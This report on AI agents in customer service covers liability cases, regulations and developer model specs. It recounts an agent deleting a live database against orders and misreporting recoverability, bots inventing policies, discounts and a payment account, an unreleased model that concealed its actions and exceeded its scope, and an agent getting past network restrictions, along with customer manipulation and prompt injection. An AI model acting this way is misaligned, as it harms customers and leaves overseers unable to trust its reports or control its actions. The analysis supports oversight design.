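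The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

- The company owed the customer a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- The customer reasonably relied on the statement.
- The customer lost something as a result.

The dispute was mostly about the third and fourth parts. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was on another page, which the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal replied that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a company's website against another. It also found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

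Moffatt bore the loss for 15 months, until the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal's figures add up to C$670.88 in damages, but it made two addition errors of C$10 each, both in the airline's favour. People also make mistakes that go uncaught, but anyone can find these because the tribunal published its working.

The decision carries less legal authority than its fame suggests. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem. The decision also offers little guidance on language models. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT came out, so the wrong answer may have come from an outdated script.

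### A login policy that didn't exist

In April 2025 Cursor, the AI code editor, began unexpectedly logging users out when they switched devices. Those who emailed customer support got a reply from "Sam", who said this was expected behaviour under a new policy. According to eWeek, Sam wrote that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

Sam was an AI support bot, and Cursor had no such policy. Fortune reports that no human was behind the email, so nobody at the company had a chance to stop it. Users posted the answer on Reddit and Hacker News, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Co-founder Michael Truell then publicly corrected it. The company lost customers and reputation, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* describes the cancellations only as reported, so we can't tell how much revenue Cursor lost.

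The mistake was discovered quickly because many programmers had the same problem and discussed it with each other. A customer who is given an invented rule about their own refund has nobody to compare it with.

### Deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which sells software development tools. He had told the agent not to make any more changes without his permission. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. It told him the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

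Lemkin lost time, and Replit's chief executive apologised and offered him a refund. Replit also began separating the databases that programmers experiment on from the ones their customers use.

Lemkin was supervising the product and paying attention. He had tried to make his approval a requirement by instructing the model, but the software around the model let the commands run anyway. By Baum and Laux's test, he was never in the loop for that action, because it went ahead without him.

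*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. (The article wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor.) Having a person on the loop, watching the agent, wouldn't have helped much, because they would have had only nine seconds to notice the command, understand it and stop it. A permission prompt could have held the command until someone responded, and restricting the agent's access could have prevented the deletion even with nobody there.

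### A shop run by Claude

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI-testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system.

The shop lost money in its first phase, in spring 2025. Anthropic reports that Claudius told customers for a time to send payments to an account it had made up, sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

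Claudius also made mistakes by failing to act. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. As with the refused kettle refund, a person approving payments would have had nothing to review.

The second phase used newer models and better tools, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) attributes much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding an AI manager helped much less. The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, which limited its value as an independent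 check.

People still had to step in. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Anthropic had kept a person in control of purchases by not giving Claudius a way to pay, but Claudius could make offers and promises to customers without approval.

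Anthropic's staff were trying to trick the agent, so the shop probably faced more manipulation than an ordinary one would. The agent's mistakes also did the staff little harm, because Anthropic could treat the losses as an experimental expense and a colleague could easily correct a false statement.

Andon Labs then gave an agent called Luna, also based on Claude, $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with two employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg, puts the shop's early losses at about $13,000. The shop was still losing money in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

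Luna also had power over job applicants and staff. It didn't always tell applicants that they were talking to an AI system. In August 2026 it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna first had to be reminded of a policy it had written itself. The dismissal may well have been fair, but Andon Labs legally employs the staff and handles personnel matters, so it is still responsible for the decision.

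### Accounts handed to strangers

In the best-documented customer-facing failure of 2026, attackers got Meta's AI support assistant to give them control of other people's Instagram accounts. Meta had announced the assistant in December 2025, saying it would make it "faster and simpler" for people to get back into locked Facebook and Instagram accounts.

Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* says that people had been discussing the weakness on Telegram since March. Meta announced on 1 June that it had fixed the problem. Its later breach notification showed that more than 20,000 people were affected, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*. If the abuse began in March, that is an average of more than 200 accounts a day.

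This mistake harmed the account owners, who weren't part of the conversation and so couldn't correct the assistant or ask it for an employee. Early reports said that even accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were vulnerable. But *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) describes the flaw as affecting accounts without it.

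An employee reviewing each account transfer might have stopped some of the thefts, but fraudsters fool support staff too. An ordinary software check that blocks a transfer until the existing owner proves their identity, whatever the assistant has concluded, would probably have been more reliable. Laboratories' agents also reached outside systems without authorisation during tests and training in 2026, but these agents were not customer-facing products.

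### When a draft becomes the company's word

These failures occur because no employee checks the agent's output before it takes effect, so they can happen even when the agent is as accurate as a supervised one. If an Air Canada employee had received the 90-day answer as a suggested reply, they could have deleted it before Moffatt saw it. Without that check, the answer reached Moffatt as a statement from the airline. A mistaken action has a more direct effect than a false statement, because it has already changed something by the time anyone objects.

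An employee wouldn't have caught every mistake, since reviewers in experiments missed most of the planted ones, and an employee in a hurry could have sent Moffatt the same answer. But an employee who makes up a login policy usually misleads only the customers they deal with that day, while one agent can give every customer the same wrong answer or, as happened at Meta, keep handing over accounts for months.

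Customers can also cause mistakes on purpose. They can keep pressing an agent until it complies, or tell it things it can't check. Wall Street Journal reporters tested Project Vend's setup in their newsroom and got the agent to give away its entire stock. Someone who isn't a customer can also manipulate an agent through prompt injection, for example in an email or an attached document.

Stricter instructions to the model help with both, but the model can still misjudge a case. Limits in the surrounding software apply whatever the model decides. If the refund tool can't pay out more than the customer originally paid, no customer can persuade the agent to exceed that amount, though they might still persuade it to give a refund they aren't owed.

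An agent's promises are harder to limit than its payments, because it can make a promise just by writing it. *AI客服傳「自作主张」生成两折优惠 英国小店取消订单 恐陷入法律纠纷* (2026) describes a small British shop where a customer spent an hour flattering the chatbot and asking it hypothetical questions, until it gave the customer a made-up code for 80% off. The customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The shop required a person to approve every discount, but the chatbot was still able to offer one. The shop cancelled the order and refunded the customer, who threatened to sue. The story comes from a single Reddit post by the owner, so some details may be wrong.

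### Whose statement is it?

If the British customer sued, *Moffatt* might not help them much. A court could doubt that someone who spent an hour coaxing a discount out of a chatbot had reasonably relied on it, and after a full refund the customer would have little loss to claim. They could still argue separately that the shop had made a binding contract, but *Moffatt* didn't decide that question.

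A larger court has since taken a similar view of who is responsible for an AI system's statements. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI summaries in its search results that falsely linked two publishers to scams. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the court called the summaries Google's own statements and rejected the defence that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The publishers had even less chance than Moffatt to catch the error, because Google was showing the summaries to other people.

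According to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026), Google will challenge the judgment and says the case concerns isolated errors in mostly accurate summaries. A low error rate could help show that a company took care, but it doesn't undo the harm that the wrong summary did to the publisher, just as a shop that decides 99% of refunds correctly still owes money to the customers it wrongly refused.

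A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. An AI app had given a user the wrong address for a university campus and promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was mistaken. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim. The court held that the promise didn't bind the provider because an AI system can't act as its representative. The provider had to warn users clearly and take reasonable measures to improve accuracy, but it didn't have to guarantee correct answers.

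The Canadian tribunal and the Chinese court reached different results, but both considered whether the company had been careless, and neither made it liable for every error. The facts also differed. The Hangzhou app was answering a general question about someone else's campus, while Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares to a person about to buy a ticket. A customer has much better reason to trust a company about its own rules, which the company can check before launch.

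It is harder to say how far a warning protects the company. Woolworths, the Australian supermarket chain, tells people who open its AI assistant that it may make mistakes, and testers found wrong prices for basic items, according to Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’*. If the warning were enough, Woolworths could leave customers to check prices themselves. The reasoning in the Munich and British Columbia rulings suggests that a warning is not enough, but neither ruling binds courts in other countries. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, found no reported South African case on the question, though they expect courts there could follow *Moffatt*.

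A chatbot can also get a company into legal trouble without promising anything. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a customer's message may itself start a legal process, such as a formal dispute about a payment. If the chatbot replies without passing the message on, the company may miss a deadline that no employee knew about.

Insurance can spread some of these costs. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that Lloyd's of London began offering cover in May 2025 for companies sued over an underperforming AI product. The cover also protects customers if the company couldn't otherwise afford to pay them, but it doesn't help those who never realise they have a claim.

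### Legal duties in late 2026

Liability applies after a mistake has done harm. Other laws tell companies in advance when a person must be involved, or at least available.

| Rule | What it requires | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
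| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Limits decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing | In force since 2018 |
| EU directive on distance financial services (2023/2673) | Customers dealing with a chatbot or similar tool can ask for a person before signing a contract, and sometimes afterwards | Applies since June 2026 |
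| Spain's customer service law (10/2025) | Large companies and providers of basic services must let customers speak to a person on request | Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt |
| US aviation law of 2024 | Airlines must offer free access to live customer service staff at all hours | In force |
| US Keep Call Centers in America Act | Would require companies to disclose AI use and transfer callers to a person in the US on request | Bill introduced in 2025 |

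The EU AI Act's most detailed rules on oversight are in Article 14. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. But the article doesn't generally require anyone to approve a decision before it takes effect, so a person on the loop can be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

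The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the July 2026 amendment, which postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The listed uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding whether to hire or dismiss them, but not ordinary refunds. If Luna's shop were in Paris, Article 14 would apply from December 2027 to a decision to dismiss a worker, but not to a decision to refuse a customer's refund.

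Article 50 does cover the agent in a shop's chat window. Disclosure might have led Cursor's users to doubt "Sam" sooner, but it doesn't give customers a way to check an answer. For example, telling a customer that a machine refused their kettle refund doesn't show them that it counted from the wrong date.

GDPR's Article 22 comes closest to a right to a human decision, but it has large exceptions. A company can automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A refused £40 refund probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but a refused loan usually is. Britain has since loosened its version of the rule, so a British shop has more freedom to automate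 decisions than a French one. It must still offer similar safeguards for significant decisions.

Laws on access to a person, like Klarna's voluntary promise in 2025, don't help a customer who believes a wrong answer and never asks for one. Access is also only useful if the employee can change the outcome. Moffatt reached Air Canada's employees several times and got an admission, but had to go to a tribunal to get the money.

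### When the human check approves almost everything

A company could meet a legal duty of human review by having an employee click "approve" on each decision. If one employee has to review 1,000 refund refusals in an eight-hour shift, they have less than 29 seconds for each. That isn't enough time to open the order, read the messages and check the refund deadline, so the company would still refuse valid claims.

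European law tries to rule out token human review. In their guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR, regulators say that human involvement must be meaningful and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, which said employees reviewed its software's fraud findings before the company cut off drivers' accounts. The court found this review little more than symbolic, so the decisions still counted as automated. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

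This test is much harder to apply to a reviewer who has authority but rarely uses it. As with permission prompts, a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer is careless, and a rule that requires only a person's approval will mostly lead to approvals rather than careful review. A regulator would therefore need to know how long reviewers spend on each case, what they can see and how many planted mistakes they catch.

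Defenders of these rules can reply that even a weak check makes a named person responsible for the decision. The customer can argue with that person, an investigator can question them, and the company can't claim that nobody decided. Having to name a reviewer may also make managers think about which decisions they are willing to automate.

This is a real benefit, but there are ways to get it without an approval click. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible although no employee had approved the chatbot's answer, and the Munich court did the same with Google. A law can also require a company to keep records and name a manager who answers for the agent, without treating a click as proof that someone examined each case.

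The click can also put responsibility on the wrong person. If the kettle customer complains, the shop can blame the employee who approved the refusal, although the shop set the pace of 1,000 cases a day and decided what appeared on the screen. Responsibility does more good when it falls on the people who can change those things. If the shop has to pay for wrong refusals whether or not an employee approved them, it gains nothing from a reviewer who only clicks, so it has a reason to pay for one who has time to look up the delivery date.

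## What developers tell models to do when nobody is checking

If a shop doesn't pay for that reviewer, the model has to make the reviewer's decisions. It must choose between asking a question and making an assumption, identify actions it can't undo before it takes them, and work out how far its task extends. It must also decide what to do when the shop's rules leave a customer worse off, what to tell customers about being an AI system, and when to pass them to an employee. The shop can write instructions about all of this, but it can't foresee every case. When the instructions don't cover a case, the model relies on what its developer trained it to do.

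OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of what they try to teach their models. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave, and Anthropic uses its long constitution, written mainly for Claude, in training. The first constitution, from 2023, was a list of principles. Fortune (2026) reported that with the January 2026 version, Anthropic wanted Claude to apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules". OpenAI relies more on ranked rules, but it also asks for good judgement where instructions don't cover a case, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the revision of 29 October 2026.

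Google's published principles for secure agents are mainly for developers. The principles are that agents should have identifiable human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. They don't specify what an agent should say to a customer.

### Asking, assuming and stopping

OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, had an "interactive" setting for whether a person was there to answer questions. The model asked about noticeably unclear requests when the setting was on, and normally answered without asking when it was off. By October 2025, OpenAI had dropped the setting and acknowledged that a model running inside another company's software can't tell whether there is a customer separate from that company, or what the customer sees (OpenAI, 2025). Unless the company explains this in its instructions, the model may write a question that nobody reads.

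Developers generally told models that couldn't ask for clarification to do the task anyway and note what was unclear, unless a misreading could do too much harm. This works well for a programmer, who can read the note before accepting the code. In customer service, the note may end up in a log or go to a customer who can't answer a question about the shop's policy.

The 2026 revision gives more guidance on when to check. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI's model should check when it expects the user might not endorse their own request on reflection. In one example, a user asks the model to order pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy before it places the order. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to order without mentioning the allergy or to tell the restaurant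 about it without asking the user.

The model can also make assumptions if the user can see and correct them. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone comparing job offers who has previously said that they want predictable hours. The model can use this preference as long as it tells them it is doing so.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to find the most plausible reading of a request and to seek clarification when the request is truly ambiguous. Waiting for an answer can waste hours on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as taking reversible steps. Anthropic considers a pause most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. The inequality for human review leads to the same conclusion, because mistakes do the most harm at that point.

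In customer service, it can be hard to recognise when an agent should take extra care. In its 2025 text, OpenAI asks models to be especially careful with tool calls that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. An agent that refuses a £40 refund by email makes such a call, but one that refuses it in a chat window only writes a reply, even though the customer loses the same amount.

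### How far the task extends

OpenAI gives the example of a model that misunderstands the scope of a task and deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The 2026 revision also tells the model not to get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. For example, an agent with a £50 limit on refunds shouldn't pay £80 as two refunds of £40 or ask another agent to pay it. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. It also wants Claude to work carefully even if nobody will check, and to be honest about what it did and didn't do.

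The October revision gives companies more control over side effects, meaning consequences of the model's actions beyond its task. OpenAI used to rank its rule about limiting and reporting side effects at the root level, which no company or user can override. The rule is now a user-level default, which either can explicitly override. thezvi regrets the change but reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change may matter more in customer service, where a shop could accept side effects that fall on its customers.

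OpenAI kept another rule about side effects at the root level. The model must treat its side effects as real, even if the task looks like a test or simulation, unless someone explicitly says otherwise. This matters for agents that deal with the public because real customers can write strange messages. An agent that mistook a furious, misspelt complaint for a test might be careless with a real account.

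### When the shop and the customer disagree

OpenAI settles conflicts between instructions with what it calls a chain of command. Its fixed rules come first, then its instructions for particular products, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. When a shop uses a model for customer service, the shop is the developer and the customer is the user, so the shop's refund policy outranks the customer's request for an exception.

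OpenAI gives developers broad latitude and trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". That may be true of a chatbot that refuses ordinary questions, because people can quickly try another. But customers often learn how strictly a shop applies its refund policy only after they have paid, when competition protects them much less.

Anthropic also puts the company deploying Claude, which it calls the operator, above the user in most conflicts. It asks Claude to follow an operator's unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. Operators can limit what Claude does for users, but they can't turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and it should refuse to help the operator treat them in ways that break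 consumer protection law. A shop could therefore tell Claude to enforce a strict deadline, but not to lie to customers about their legal rights.

The two developers largely agree on disclosure. A company can give the model another name, but the model must not pretend to be human. A customer who gets a reply from "Sam" may still assume that Sam is a person and never ask. The EU's legal duty of disclosure covers that case better than either document does.

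Handing a case to a person depends even more on the company. A model can recognise that it shouldn't decide alone, but it can't transfer a customer unless the company has built a way to do so and has an employee available. Anthropic takes a similar view of approvals in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*. Its example is an agent that finds a company is overspending on software subscriptions. The company would probably want a person to approve any cancellations, but it has to set up that approval itself.

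### A refund one day late

Suppose the shop that sold the kettle also takes back unused goods for 30 days after delivery. A £40 lamp arrived on 20 March, and the customer asks to return it on 20 April, which is day 31. They explain that they have been in hospital. The policy doesn't mention illness.

A model that drafts replies for an employee doesn't have to resolve this. It can write a polite refusal and add a note that the request is one day late, that the customer reports a hospital stay, and that the policy doesn't cover it. The employee may know that the manager always allows a few days' grace, or can ask, so settling the question takes about a minute.

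A model acting alone can't leave such a note and move on. It could ask the customer for the dates of the hospital stay or a discharge letter, but the letter would only confirm the stay, and the model still wouldn't know whether the shop accepts illness as a reason. It would also collect medical information that the shop might not need. Under OpenAI's chain of command, an attached document has no authority of its own, so the model would treat even a letter that said "refund this patient" only as evidence.

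Only the shop can answer the question that matters, and nobody from the shop is in the conversation. This is the main difference from the pad thai example, where the person who asked can also answer. Here a person is present but can't make the decision, which is why the old "interactive" setting would have been too simple for customer service.

Refusing would follow the letter of the instructions, because the deadline has passed and the shop outranks the customer. However, OpenAI also asks models to consider the intent behind an instruction. The shop probably set a deadline to stop people returning goods after months of use, and accepting an unused lamp one day late would hardly defeat that purpose. If the model refuses, it should say only that the policy allows 30 days and that it can't make an exception. If it said that the shop never makes exceptions for illness, it would be inventing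 a policy, as Cursor's support bot did.

Making an exception would be kind and might be what the manager wants, but the shop hasn't authorised it. The agent may also make the same exception for everyone who mentions a hospital, and customers may soon learn that this works.

Handing over the case seems best here. The agent can record that the customer asked on 20 April and explain that an employee will decide, without promising a refund. If the shop can't transfer cases, the agent should at least say that it can't settle the question and tell the customer how to contact the shop.

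That answer is an inference from the two documents, as neither developer states it for a case like this. thezvi complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The shop could make this case easy by adding one sentence to its policy, such as "We accept returns up to a week late after a serious illness." The agent could then make the exception without involving the employee.

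### Asking too often or too rarely

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests, of which 950 are clear and 50 are as uncertain as the lamp. It makes mistakes on 1% of the clear requests and half of the uncertain ones. Each mistake costs the shop or the customer £40, and each handover costs £5 of an employee's time. For simplicity, assume that employees always decide correctly.

| What the agent hands over | Cost of handovers | Cost of mistakes | Total |
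|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | £1,380 | £1,380 |
| The 50 uncertain cases | £250 | £380 | £630 |
| 50 cases at random | £250 | £1,311 | £1,561 |
| Everything | £5,000 | £0 | £5,000 |

An agent that asks an employee about every case is the most expensive, and employees would probably start approving cases without reading them. An agent that asks about the wrong cases is also worse than one that never asks. Asking saves money only if the agent can tell which cases are uncertain, and the agent in the kettle example saw no reason to ask.

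With these figures, a handover is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above £5 ÷ £40, or 12.5%. A shop that counts only its own losses would hand over fewer likely refusals. The model's developer can't set this threshold for every shop, because it depends on what a mistake costs and who pays.

### Whether models follow the instructions

Both developers say that their models don't fully behave as described. Anthropic warns of this in the constitution and promises to report the differences in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's tests. OpenAI gave a similar warning about its October revision, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

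OpenAI has also measured how well its models comply with the Model Spec. Its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Among earlier models, those that reasoned before answering complied clearly more often than those that didn't. OpenAI thinks the overall improvement is partly real, but notes that newer models had an advantage because the Spec changed after the older ones were trained.

A model that scores 86% may mishandle more or fewer than 14% of a shop's customers, because the test cases may be harder or easier than the shop's own. The score also averages results across many rules, though a model that exceeds its authority is a much bigger problem for a shop than one that writes in the wrong style.

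In Salesforce's test, models that asked more questions tended to do better, and Anthropic found that Claude Code often stops to ask on complex tasks. These results suggest that models can ask and that asking helps, but they don't show whether models ask about the right cases.

Models have had more trouble staying in scope than one might expect from the written rules. In one case, Claude tried to use full administrative control to set up read-only access to billing records.

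### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a developer holding back a product because of these failures. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and add it to ChatGPT and Codex. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its authority without checking back.

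Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe, but had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

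This explanation is plausible because an agent can have trouble telling an obstacle from a deliberate limit. If a refund tool rejects a payment, the agent may have mistyped the order number and should try again, or the shop may have blocked the payment on purpose and the agent should stop. A developer who trains a model to finish more tasks could easily make it worse at stopping when it should.

Exceeding scope and reporting inaccurately is worse than doing either alone. A manager who reads the agent's summaries could find and reverse an unauthorised refund, but not if the summaries leave it out. Anyone reviewing finished work therefore needs records that the agent didn't write, such as the payment system's log.

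Neither article gives a failure rate, so it is unknown how often GPT-6.1 Astra would have done this in a shop. OpenAI also didn't require perfect behaviour before releasing a model. Weeks earlier, it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra despite saying the model was more likely than earlier ones to conceal or disguise its reasoning (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

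### Why written rules need outside limits

The rules in these documents don't by themselves stop a model from breaking them. Jason Lemkin told his agent not to make changes without his permission, and it deleted his database anyway. Developers can train a model on their rules, which users can't do with their instructions, but GPT-6.1 Astra's test results suggest that developers' rules can fail too. Better models may not solve the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that progress in intelligence "does not guarantee progress in alignment", meaning that a more capable model won't necessarily act on human values.

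The developers don't claim that written rules are enough. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as one part of a strategy alongside testing, monitoring and usage policies, and accepts that model behaviour alone can't remove every risk. In 2026 it also told two members of Congress that it was developing ways to shut its models down automatically. In the constitution, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues list not undermining human oversight first among the qualities they want in Claude. In a new section of the October Model Spec, OpenAI similarly asks its model to support correction and shutdown, and to report signs that oversight has failed.

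This reply is reasonable, because rules and outside limits are good at different things. A cap on refunds holds even when the model misjudges a case, but it can't determine whether a hospital stay excuses a late return. Outside limits can also have gaps. Digital Trends reports that one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's network restrictions during training.

A model that breaks other rules may also break the rule to support oversight. A shop therefore shouldn't count an instruction to report mistakes as a separate safeguard. It needs at least one check that works even if the model misreports what it did.

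Written rules are still useful because they give testers something definite to measure. A shop can test its own policy this way before launch. It could run the lamp case a hundred times, with the customer's message worded differently each time, and count how often the agent refuses, refunds the customer or hands over the case. If the agent refunds the customer in 60 runs and refuses in 40, the shop should write a rule about illness before it looks for a better model.
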